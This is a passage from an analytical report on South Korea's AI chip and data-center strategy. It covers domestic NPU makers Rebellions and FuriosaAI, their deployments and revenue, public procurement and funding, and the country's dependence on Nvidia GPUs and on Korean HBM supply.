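For robots, Korea would probably export more equipment and software than tokens. It could sell the shipyard a modular data center with Korean NPUs and a Korean model, and leave only the slower planning to servers in Korea. The payments in the table would change little, except that Americans would be paid for the electricity and construction. The government's plans already partly follow this approach. *South Korea links physical AI, AI-RAN and data centers in export strategy* (Li, 2026) includes AI-RAN among the technologies that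 Korea wants to combine for export. AI-RAN is mobile network equipment that can also run AI models, which would bring the processors closer to the machines.

### Who would put the stack together

A company like Google designs its own processors, data centers and models, and one management decides how they should fit together. Nobody in Korea has that role. Ahn Hyun, the chief development officer of SK hynix, made this point at an engineering forum in December 2025, a week after Ha's interview. He said Korean companies have many of the technologies but work separately, and nobody has settled who should set the specifications when hardware has to change. He proposed that the government lead an alliance that would work as a national "virtual big tech company". Its common platform would be an AI data center connecting Korean memory with chips from Korea's fabless companies. Ahn thought the effort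 would take about ten years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyun Ahn*.

SK hynix would gain from such a platform by selling it memory, but the reported split between Naver and Samsung over Mach-1 supports Ahn's diagnosis. The split is also a reason to doubt his remedy. A chief executive can order a company's cloud division to use its chip division's product and accept the losses while the product improves, but no one has that authority over the members of a virtual company, which have their own shareholders and are in some cases rivals.

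Financial News' *Government and Companies Must Become One Team* (2026) reported that Ha has also called for the government and companies to work as one team, but his committee can't tell companies which processors to buy. The government could instead create demand by buying AI services, and speakers at the July seminar disagreed about whether it should. Lee Dong-soo, a committee member, argued that government demand had helped start the American internet and aerospace industries, and that AI needed the same. Samsung's Lee Yoon-soo opposed such purchases and wanted the government to concentrate on training people and easing rules on data, copyright and privacy.

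### Competing stacks and imported GPUs

Ha acknowledged on 8 September that the United States, China, France and the UAE were also pursuing full-stack exports, but said the most important thing was to turn AI into industrial products quickly and combine it with Korea's strength in manufacturing. Industry is a reasonable choice of market, since Korea can test systems in its own shipyards, car plants and chip factories before selling them. China has all of these too, so the manufacturing argument is less convincing against it, and Ha's December argument about trust matters more. The committee still presents Korea as a trusted AI partner as well as a core supplier, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*.

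But trust has limits as a selling point. Ha wants Korea to become an "irreplaceable" part of the world's AI supply chain, but a buyer that followed his advice on sovereign AI would avoid irreplaceable suppliers. Korea might do better with such buyers by selling the layers separately, so that a customer could run its own model on Korean chips or a Korean model on chips from another supplier.

As long as the Korean stack runs on Nvidia's GPUs, Washington could also restrict the hardware. The effect would be slower than in June because installed GPUs would keep working, but Korea could not add more or replace them. American rules can also apply when a company sends American chips from one foreign country to another, so a Korean firm that wanted to sell a data center full of Nvidia GPUs in the Gulf might need U.S. permission.

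Ha has promised to diversify the supply chain, according to Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026), and in Jeju he described memory as one of Korea's strong cards. Nvidia can't build its main AI processors without HBM, so cutting Korea off would hurt the United States. But using memory as leverage would require Korea to threaten to withhold its most valuable product from its best customers. Korean NPUs would reduce Korea's exposure more directly, at least for inference, but they wouldn't remove it, because chip designers everywhere, including in Korea, rely on design software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence.

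## Putting Korean memory and NPUs into Korean data centers

Korean NPUs already run a few commercial services, but sales are very low. Rebellions and FuriosaAI, the two leading designers of data-center NPUs, had combined sales of less than 38 billion won (about $26 million) in 2025. So far the government has supported them more with capital than with orders.

### The problem of the first customer

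A data center operator that buys the wrong processor can lose much more than the price of the chip, because its services may fail under heavy traffic. Buyers therefore want proof from real use, which a new chip can't get until somebody buys it. Korean chip designers described this problem at a National Assembly forum on 10 September, saying they needed large deployments at home before they could win orders abroad, as 권 (2026) reported in *"엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소*. An executive of DeepX, which makes NPUs for cameras and other devices, said big foreign customers demand quality guarantees of three to ten years, while Rebellions, another Korean NPU designer, is only six years old.

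Software is the other obstacle. Most developers write AI programs in PyTorch, an open-source framework, which uses CUDA to run the calculations on an Nvidia GPU. An NPU needs its own compiler to translate the program into instructions for the chip, and new kinds of model may contain operations that the compiler handles badly. Rebellions has built its software on PyTorch and other open tools so that customers don't have to rewrite their programs. Its chief executive, Sunghyun Park, told Hertz that this reduces the chip's performance by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Using open tools also makes customers easier to lose, since a company that can switch from Nvidia to Rebellions without much work can also switch to another supplier.

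Korea's memory makers have had less of this problem. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association told the forum that well-made memory sells because it follows common standards, whereas AI processors depend on the software and systems around them.

### Two chips and the evidence for them

Samsung manufactures Rebellions' chips on its 5- and 4-nanometer processes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Growth Momentum Fueled by the National Growth Fund*. The newest, the Rebel100, packages four pieces of silicon with 144 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Rebellions has memory partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix, so the Rebel100 comes close to the all-Korean processor in Ha's strategy.

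FuriosaAI designs its main chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), in Korea, and SK hynix supplies its 48 gigabytes of HBM3 memory, but TSMC manufactures the chip in Taiwan. Policymakers who want to favor Korean chips would have to decide whether Korean design is enough.

Rebellions claims that its Rebel100 performs about as well as Nvidia's H200 while using less power. Similar performance is plausible because both chips read memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, which largely determines how fast they can generate an answer, provided that Rebellions' software is good enough to use that speed. The power saving rests on the company's own figures, and Park's figure of two to three times better efficiency is a target. The H200 is also an older chip that went on sale in 2024, and its successor, the B200, reads memory at 8 terabytes a second.

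The science ministry is trying to replace such claims with a common set of tests called K-Perf. Asia Business Daily's *First Public Release of Domestic NPU Performance Indicator* reported that the ministry launched the tests in December 2025 with a council that includes both companies. Kim (2026) reports in *Japanese Firm Sohbank Sets Sights on Domestic NPU Company* that Rebellions ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a single card at 16-bit precision in a pilot round. The 16 bits probably describe the arithmetic, not the stored weights, because the model's roughly 117 billion weights would fill 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each, far more than the card holds. OpenAI released most of them in a 4-bit format that takes up a little over 60 gigabytes. The test showed that the model fits and runs on the card, but a buyer would also need to know how many tokens the card produces per second and per watt with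 many users at once.

The best-known test of RNGD came from a potential customer. LG (2023) announced that its AI research institute would try the chip with EXAONE, LG's own language model. In July 2025, FuriosaAI reported that LG had measured 2.25 times as much performance per watt with RNGD as with GPUs. This is better evidence than a designer's own benchmark because LG had a reason to find faults. But like the eightfold claim for Mach-1, the ratio depends on which GPU was used and how busy it was.

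### Deployments, revenue and delayed listings

The table lists the main data-center deployments. Most entries come from *Korean NPU makers seek track records ahead of potential IPOs* (Nam, 2026), and the SK Telecom date comes from KoreaTechDesk.

| Customer | NPU | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Rebellions ATOM | The AI assistant A.Dot | In service since December 2025 |
| KT Cloud | Rebellions ATOM | Cloud computing | In service |
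| Ulsan and South Gyeongsang Province | Rebellions ATOM-Max | Detecting fires and suspicious activity in surveillance video | Supply announced in August 2026 |
| Samsung SDS | FuriosaAI RNGD | Renting out NPUs by cloud | Launched in July 2026 |
| I/ONX HPC and Velox (Sweden) | FuriosaAI RNGD | AI data center | 1,800 chips in the first phase, more than 8,800 planned in total |
| Equinix (Portugal) | FuriosaAI RNGD | Servers in a Lisbon data center | Agreed |

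SK Telecom's assistant is the most useful reference deployment for Rebellions because it serves the public every day. Rebellions has also run A.X K1, SK Telecom's model with more than 500 billion weights, on one of its own servers, but only as a demonstration. The Swedish order is the largest with a published size. The number of chips in its first phase is less than 1% of the 260,000 Nvidia GPUs that Korea's government and companies have secured, and each RNGD is a much smaller chip than those GPUs.

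Sales are small too. The Korean technology newspaper ETNews put 2025 revenue at 32 billion won for Rebellions and 5.7 billion won for FuriosaAI. Rebellions' finance chief described the 32 billion won to Kim as orders, so revenue may have been lower. Investors value Rebellions at 3.4 trillion won, about 106 times that figure, and FuriosaAI at around 3 trillion won, more than 500 times its revenue.

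These ratios help explain why both companies are waiting to go public. Rebellions had been expected to list in 2026 but now aims for the first half of 2027, after it begins supplying the Rebel100 in volume. FuriosaAI is aiming for late 2028. It has fallen behind schedule before. In 2023 it planned to start mass-producing RNGD in the first half of 2024, but in July 2026 mass production was still one of the main uses for its new funding.

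### Public procurement

In August 2025, the science ministry and the state procurement agency created two categories, AI servers and AI computing cards, in the government's online marketplace. By February 2026, seven Korean firms had registered 13 products there, ETNews reported. Two of the products, both from the startup Mobilint, had also been designated as innovative products, which can lead to trial purchases by the state. Registration makes it easier for agencies to buy NPUs, but it doesn't fund the purchase or give them a reason to choose NPUs over GPUs. The surveillance centers in Ulsan and South Gyeongsang are the clearest sign of public-sector demand so far.

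More money may come from a 250 billion won ($169 million) project to try out Korean NPUs. Park told Kim that Rebellions wanted to join the project, whose budget is nearly eight times the company's 2025 sales. In June, the science minister also pointed to $30 million in export contracts for Korean AI chips and promised a technical support center, according to 윤 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 완성 위한 핵심 기반 마련"…'K-AI 반도체' 확산 주력*.

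The most important public customer could be the National AI Computing Center, now under construction at Haenam in the southwest. It will cost about 2.5 trillion won, draw up to 40 megawatts and open in 2028. At the September forum, Park asked the government to base tenders for such projects on the measured performance of any AI accelerator instead of the specifications of a foreign GPU. This is reasonable, because a tender that requires CUDA, for example, rules out every NPU before anyone has tested one. Performance-based tenders would also require Rebellions to win contracts on performance, which a quota would not.

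Ha heard similar complaints on 19 November, when he met seven NPU companies in the nearby city of Gwangju. They told him they struggled to test their chips in real services and find early users, as 이 (2026) reported in *국산 NPU 7개사 만난 국가AI전략위…"실증부터 판로까지 지원"*. Ha said a chip becomes competitive only once people have tested and used it in the field. His committee's task force on the Korean AI stack plans more trials of Korean models on Korean NPUs. A local agency is also preparing an NPU testing center with a national standards body and working with the science ministry to plan a computing center that would use only NPUs. Developers could fix their software at the NPU-only center, but it would provide little evidence of whether operators with a free choice want the chips. A foreign buyer would learn more from a mixed data center where NPUs had taken over work from GPUs.

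### The National Growth Fund

The National Growth Fund is a 150 trillion won program that invests public and private money in strategic industries. In March 2026, it made its first direct investment, in Rebellions. The company received 300 billion won (about $200 million) of public money and 340 billion won from private investors led by Mirae Asset. Two months later, the fund approved an investment in FuriosaAI as part of a planned round of about 800 billion won, ETNews reported.

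These companies need capital because a chip designer has to pay for development, manufacturing masks and factory time long before it sells anything. Rebellions' finance chief told Asia Business Daily that the money would also let the company secure HBM in advance, which is valuable during a shortage. He expects the government's backing to reassure foreign investors.

The fund's investment will do less to reassure customers than investors, because an investor can profit if Rebellions succeeds in five years, but a data center operator needs the chip to work next month. The fund's 300 billion won in public capital is more than nine times the company's 2025 sales. The trade ministry also plans to spend 1 trillion won on research to develop ten advanced Korean NPUs, according to the title of its article in a magazine from the Korea Development Institute, KDI (2026). Each of those chips would also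 need a first customer.

### What the megaprojects would pay for

The largest planned investments are in three megaprojects that the government announced in June 2026. According to the consulting firm Samil PwC, companies would build four memory factories in the southwest for 800 trillion won (about $540 billion). SK, GS, Naver and others would invest about 550 trillion won (about $370 billion) in AI data centers, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the first phase. The plan also includes developing suppliers of NPUs, servers, cloud services and cooling equipment. The third project covers robots and other physical AI.

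| Program | Amount (won) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund's stake in Rebellions | 300 billion | Invested in March 2026 |
| Trials of Korean NPUs | 250 billion | Government project; Rebellions hoped to join in July 2026 |
| Research on ten NPUs | 1 trillion | Planned |
| National AI Computing Center | 2.5 trillion | Under construction |
| Megaproject: AI data centers | About 550 trillion | Pledged |
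| Megaproject: memory factories | 800 trillion | Pledged |

The pledges at the bottom are far larger than the money that has reached an NPU designer. The 800 trillion won is about 80 times the national AI budget for 2026, so nearly all of it would have to come from companies. It equals a little over a year of Samsung's and SK hynix's combined DRAM revenue at the third quarter's rate. The two companies could afford it if memory prices stayed high, but new factories tend to bring prices down. These factories would make memory, which Korea already sells easily.

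The data centers matter more for NPUs. Their planned cost works out to about 65 trillion won per gigawatt, close to the National AI Computing Center's 62.5 trillion. Both figures are too high for buildings and electrical equipment alone, so they presumably include processors, whose suppliers would receive a large part of the 550 trillion won.

Korean designers couldn't yet supply many NPUs. If NPUs took 5% of the first phase, or 420 megawatts, and each chip used one kilowatt including its share of the server and cooling, the operators would need 420,000 of them. Kim Joo-young, who runs the NPU startup HyperAccel, told the September forum that building a prototype is quite different from reliably supplying 10,000 cards a month. Even at that rate, supplying 420,000 would take three and a half years. Rebellions' finance chief said in July that the company already couldn't meet demand.

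### Ha's condition for operators

To turn the data center boom into orders for Korean hardware, Ha proposed in his speech on 2 September that central and local governments help operators with electricity, water, land, tax relief and lighter regulation. In return, operators would adopt Korean AI chips and servers and contribute to the regional economy, for example by offering cheap computing to local schools and startups, iNews24 reported. He also wanted the conditions for building data centers to cover waste heat reuse and local grid stability.

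The proposal has no budget, and operators would bear most of its cost. It could still be powerful because a data center can't open without electricity, so the government has more leverage than any subsidy would give it. But Ha also said Korea must build quickly, by 2029, to attract demand from the United States and elsewhere. American tenants will mostly bring software written for Nvidia's GPUs, and a requirement to install NPUs might send them to another country. Operators could also easily satisfy a requirement based on the number of chips by installing NPUs and leaving them idle. The requirement would work better if it were based on the number of requests the NPUs served, or applied only to services for Korean users.

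Tax relief for buying Korean chips could also violate World Trade Organization rules, which prohibit subsidies that a company receives only if it uses domestic goods instead of imported ones. The United States would have a motive to object, since most of the lost sales would be Nvidia's. Park's idea of judging every accelerator by its performance would be easier to defend, but it would not guarantee Korean companies any sales.

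Ha presented this as a proposal, and his committee has no power to impose it.

### Should the government create demand?

Speakers at the committee's seminar on 20 July disagreed about government purchases of AI agents, and their arguments also apply to NPUs. Lee Dong-soo wanted the state to provide the initial demand because companies struggle to predict the return on AI investment early on. Samsung's Lee Yoon-soo wanted the state to do only what individual companies can't do for themselves, iNews24 reported.

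Lee Dong-soo's argument is stronger for NPUs than for AI agents, because a company can try an AI agent for a month and cancel it, while an NPU customer has to buy hardware and adapt software to it. Every later customer can also use what the first large customer learns for free, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. The government can pay for that information because it benefits if the whole industry grows. FuriosaAI's chief executive, June Paik, went further at the September forum and asked for Korean chips to be deployed boldly and on a large scale to create a market.

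Lee Yoon-soo's caution is still useful. A startup that can count on government orders has less reason to fix the software problems that put off private buyers, and foreign customers may discount a track record built on purchases the state largely arranged. (Lee works in Samsung's mobile division, so he doesn't necessarily share the view of the people at Samsung who make Rebellions' chips.) The best compromise would be for the government to buy in stages, starting with chips for services that can tolerate some failures and buying more only if the chips meet published targets for cost and reliability. K-Perf could supply the targets if the ministry published full results.

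### Buying GPUs while preparing to replace them

Ha called the supply of GPUs his committee's most effective work of the year. The government plans to keep buying them. In December 2025, the science minister set targets of 50,000 GPUs by 2028 and, with private companies, 200,000 by 2030, according to Financial News (2025). The same month, Rebellions' executives complained that public spending on AI infrastructure went mainly to GPUs, KoreaTechDesk reported.

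The two policies are partly compatible. Korean data-center NPUs don't train large models, and if Korea waited for Korean training chips, it would have no models to run on its NPUs. But GPUs also do inference, so a GPU bought for training in 2026 may be a cheap inference machine by 2029, when Korean NPUs should be arriving in volume. Engineers who spend those three years writing for CUDA will also be more reluctant to leave it. Korea can limit this effect if the developers of its publicly funded models prepare NPU versions from the start, which the committee's trials seem meant to encourage.

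At the Gwangju meeting, Ha said that uncertainty over the leadership of Nvidia, which dominates AI chips, could help Korean NPUs. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the committee had held an emergency meeting about GPU supplies. Four days later, Nvidia reinstated Huang, as NPR (November 2026) reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. A buyer worried about Nvidia's management would probably turn first to another established supplier such as AMD anyway. The ministry signed a cooperation agreement with AMD in July and then discussed with Korean chip firms how to build a more open system, according to 정 (2026), in *국산 NPU업계 “개방형 AI 인프라 생태계 구축해야”*. Working with AMD could weaken Nvidia's hold on Korea but leave the country just as dependent on American chips.

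Rebellions is moving closer to Nvidia. Park met Huang in California in August, and *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (Dina, 2026) described a possible deal in which Nvidia would license the startup's technology and hire its staff. That would have been awkward for the government, which had invested in the company five months earlier. In November, Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom signed a memorandum with the science ministry's support. Nvidia announced that Rebellions will use its NVLink Fusion to connect the startup's next chip, the R200, to Nvidia's data center systems, and that SK Telecom plans to install the combination. *Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom sign NVLink Fusion MOU* (de Looper, 2026) reports that Rebellions hasn't disclosed the R200's specifications.

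The agreement could help a lot with the first-customer problem. An operator could add some NPUs to a system it already trusts and might, for example, use the GPUs to process long prompts and the NPUs to generate the answers. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) reported that the ministry hopes the agreement will also open foreign markets. But the operator would still need Nvidia for the connections and much of the surrounding hardware, so although Rebellions may sell more chips this way, each one would do less to reduce Korea's dependence on Nvidia.

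### Whose processors Korean memory goes into

Samsung and SK hynix sell most of their HBM to foreign companies, especially Nvidia, whose processors the Korean NPUs are supposed to replace. *삼성·SK, SEDEX서 차세대 HBM 격돌…AI칩·소부장도 총출동* (권, 2026) reports that both now supply HBM4 in volume and have sent customers samples of the next version, HBM4E. Samsung and SK hynix have little reason to offend these customers for two startups.

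The conflict is smaller than it looks because the Korean chips also need HBM. A Rebel100 contains 144 gigabytes of it and an H200 contains 141, so a data center that replaced each H200 with a Rebel100 would buy about the same amount of memory. Samsung would also gain because it manufactures the Rebel100's processor, while TSMC makes Nvidia's, and SK hynix would gain as an investor in Rebellions. Neither company would have the same interest in a chip like Mach-1, which was supposed to avoid HBM.

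The more immediate problem is the HBM shortage. Memory makers have to decide whom to supply first, and orders from Korean NPU makers are tiny. The 1,800 RNGD chips for the first phase in Sweden contain about 86 terabytes of HBM, as much as 300 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Korea alone has secured more than 10,000 GPUs of that generation. A memory maker that supplied its largest customers first would leave Rebellions and FuriosaAI near the back of the queue, even though they are Korean. Ha's committee could help by asking Samsung and SK hynix to reserve a small share of their output for Korean NPUs, which would cost them very little at present volumes.
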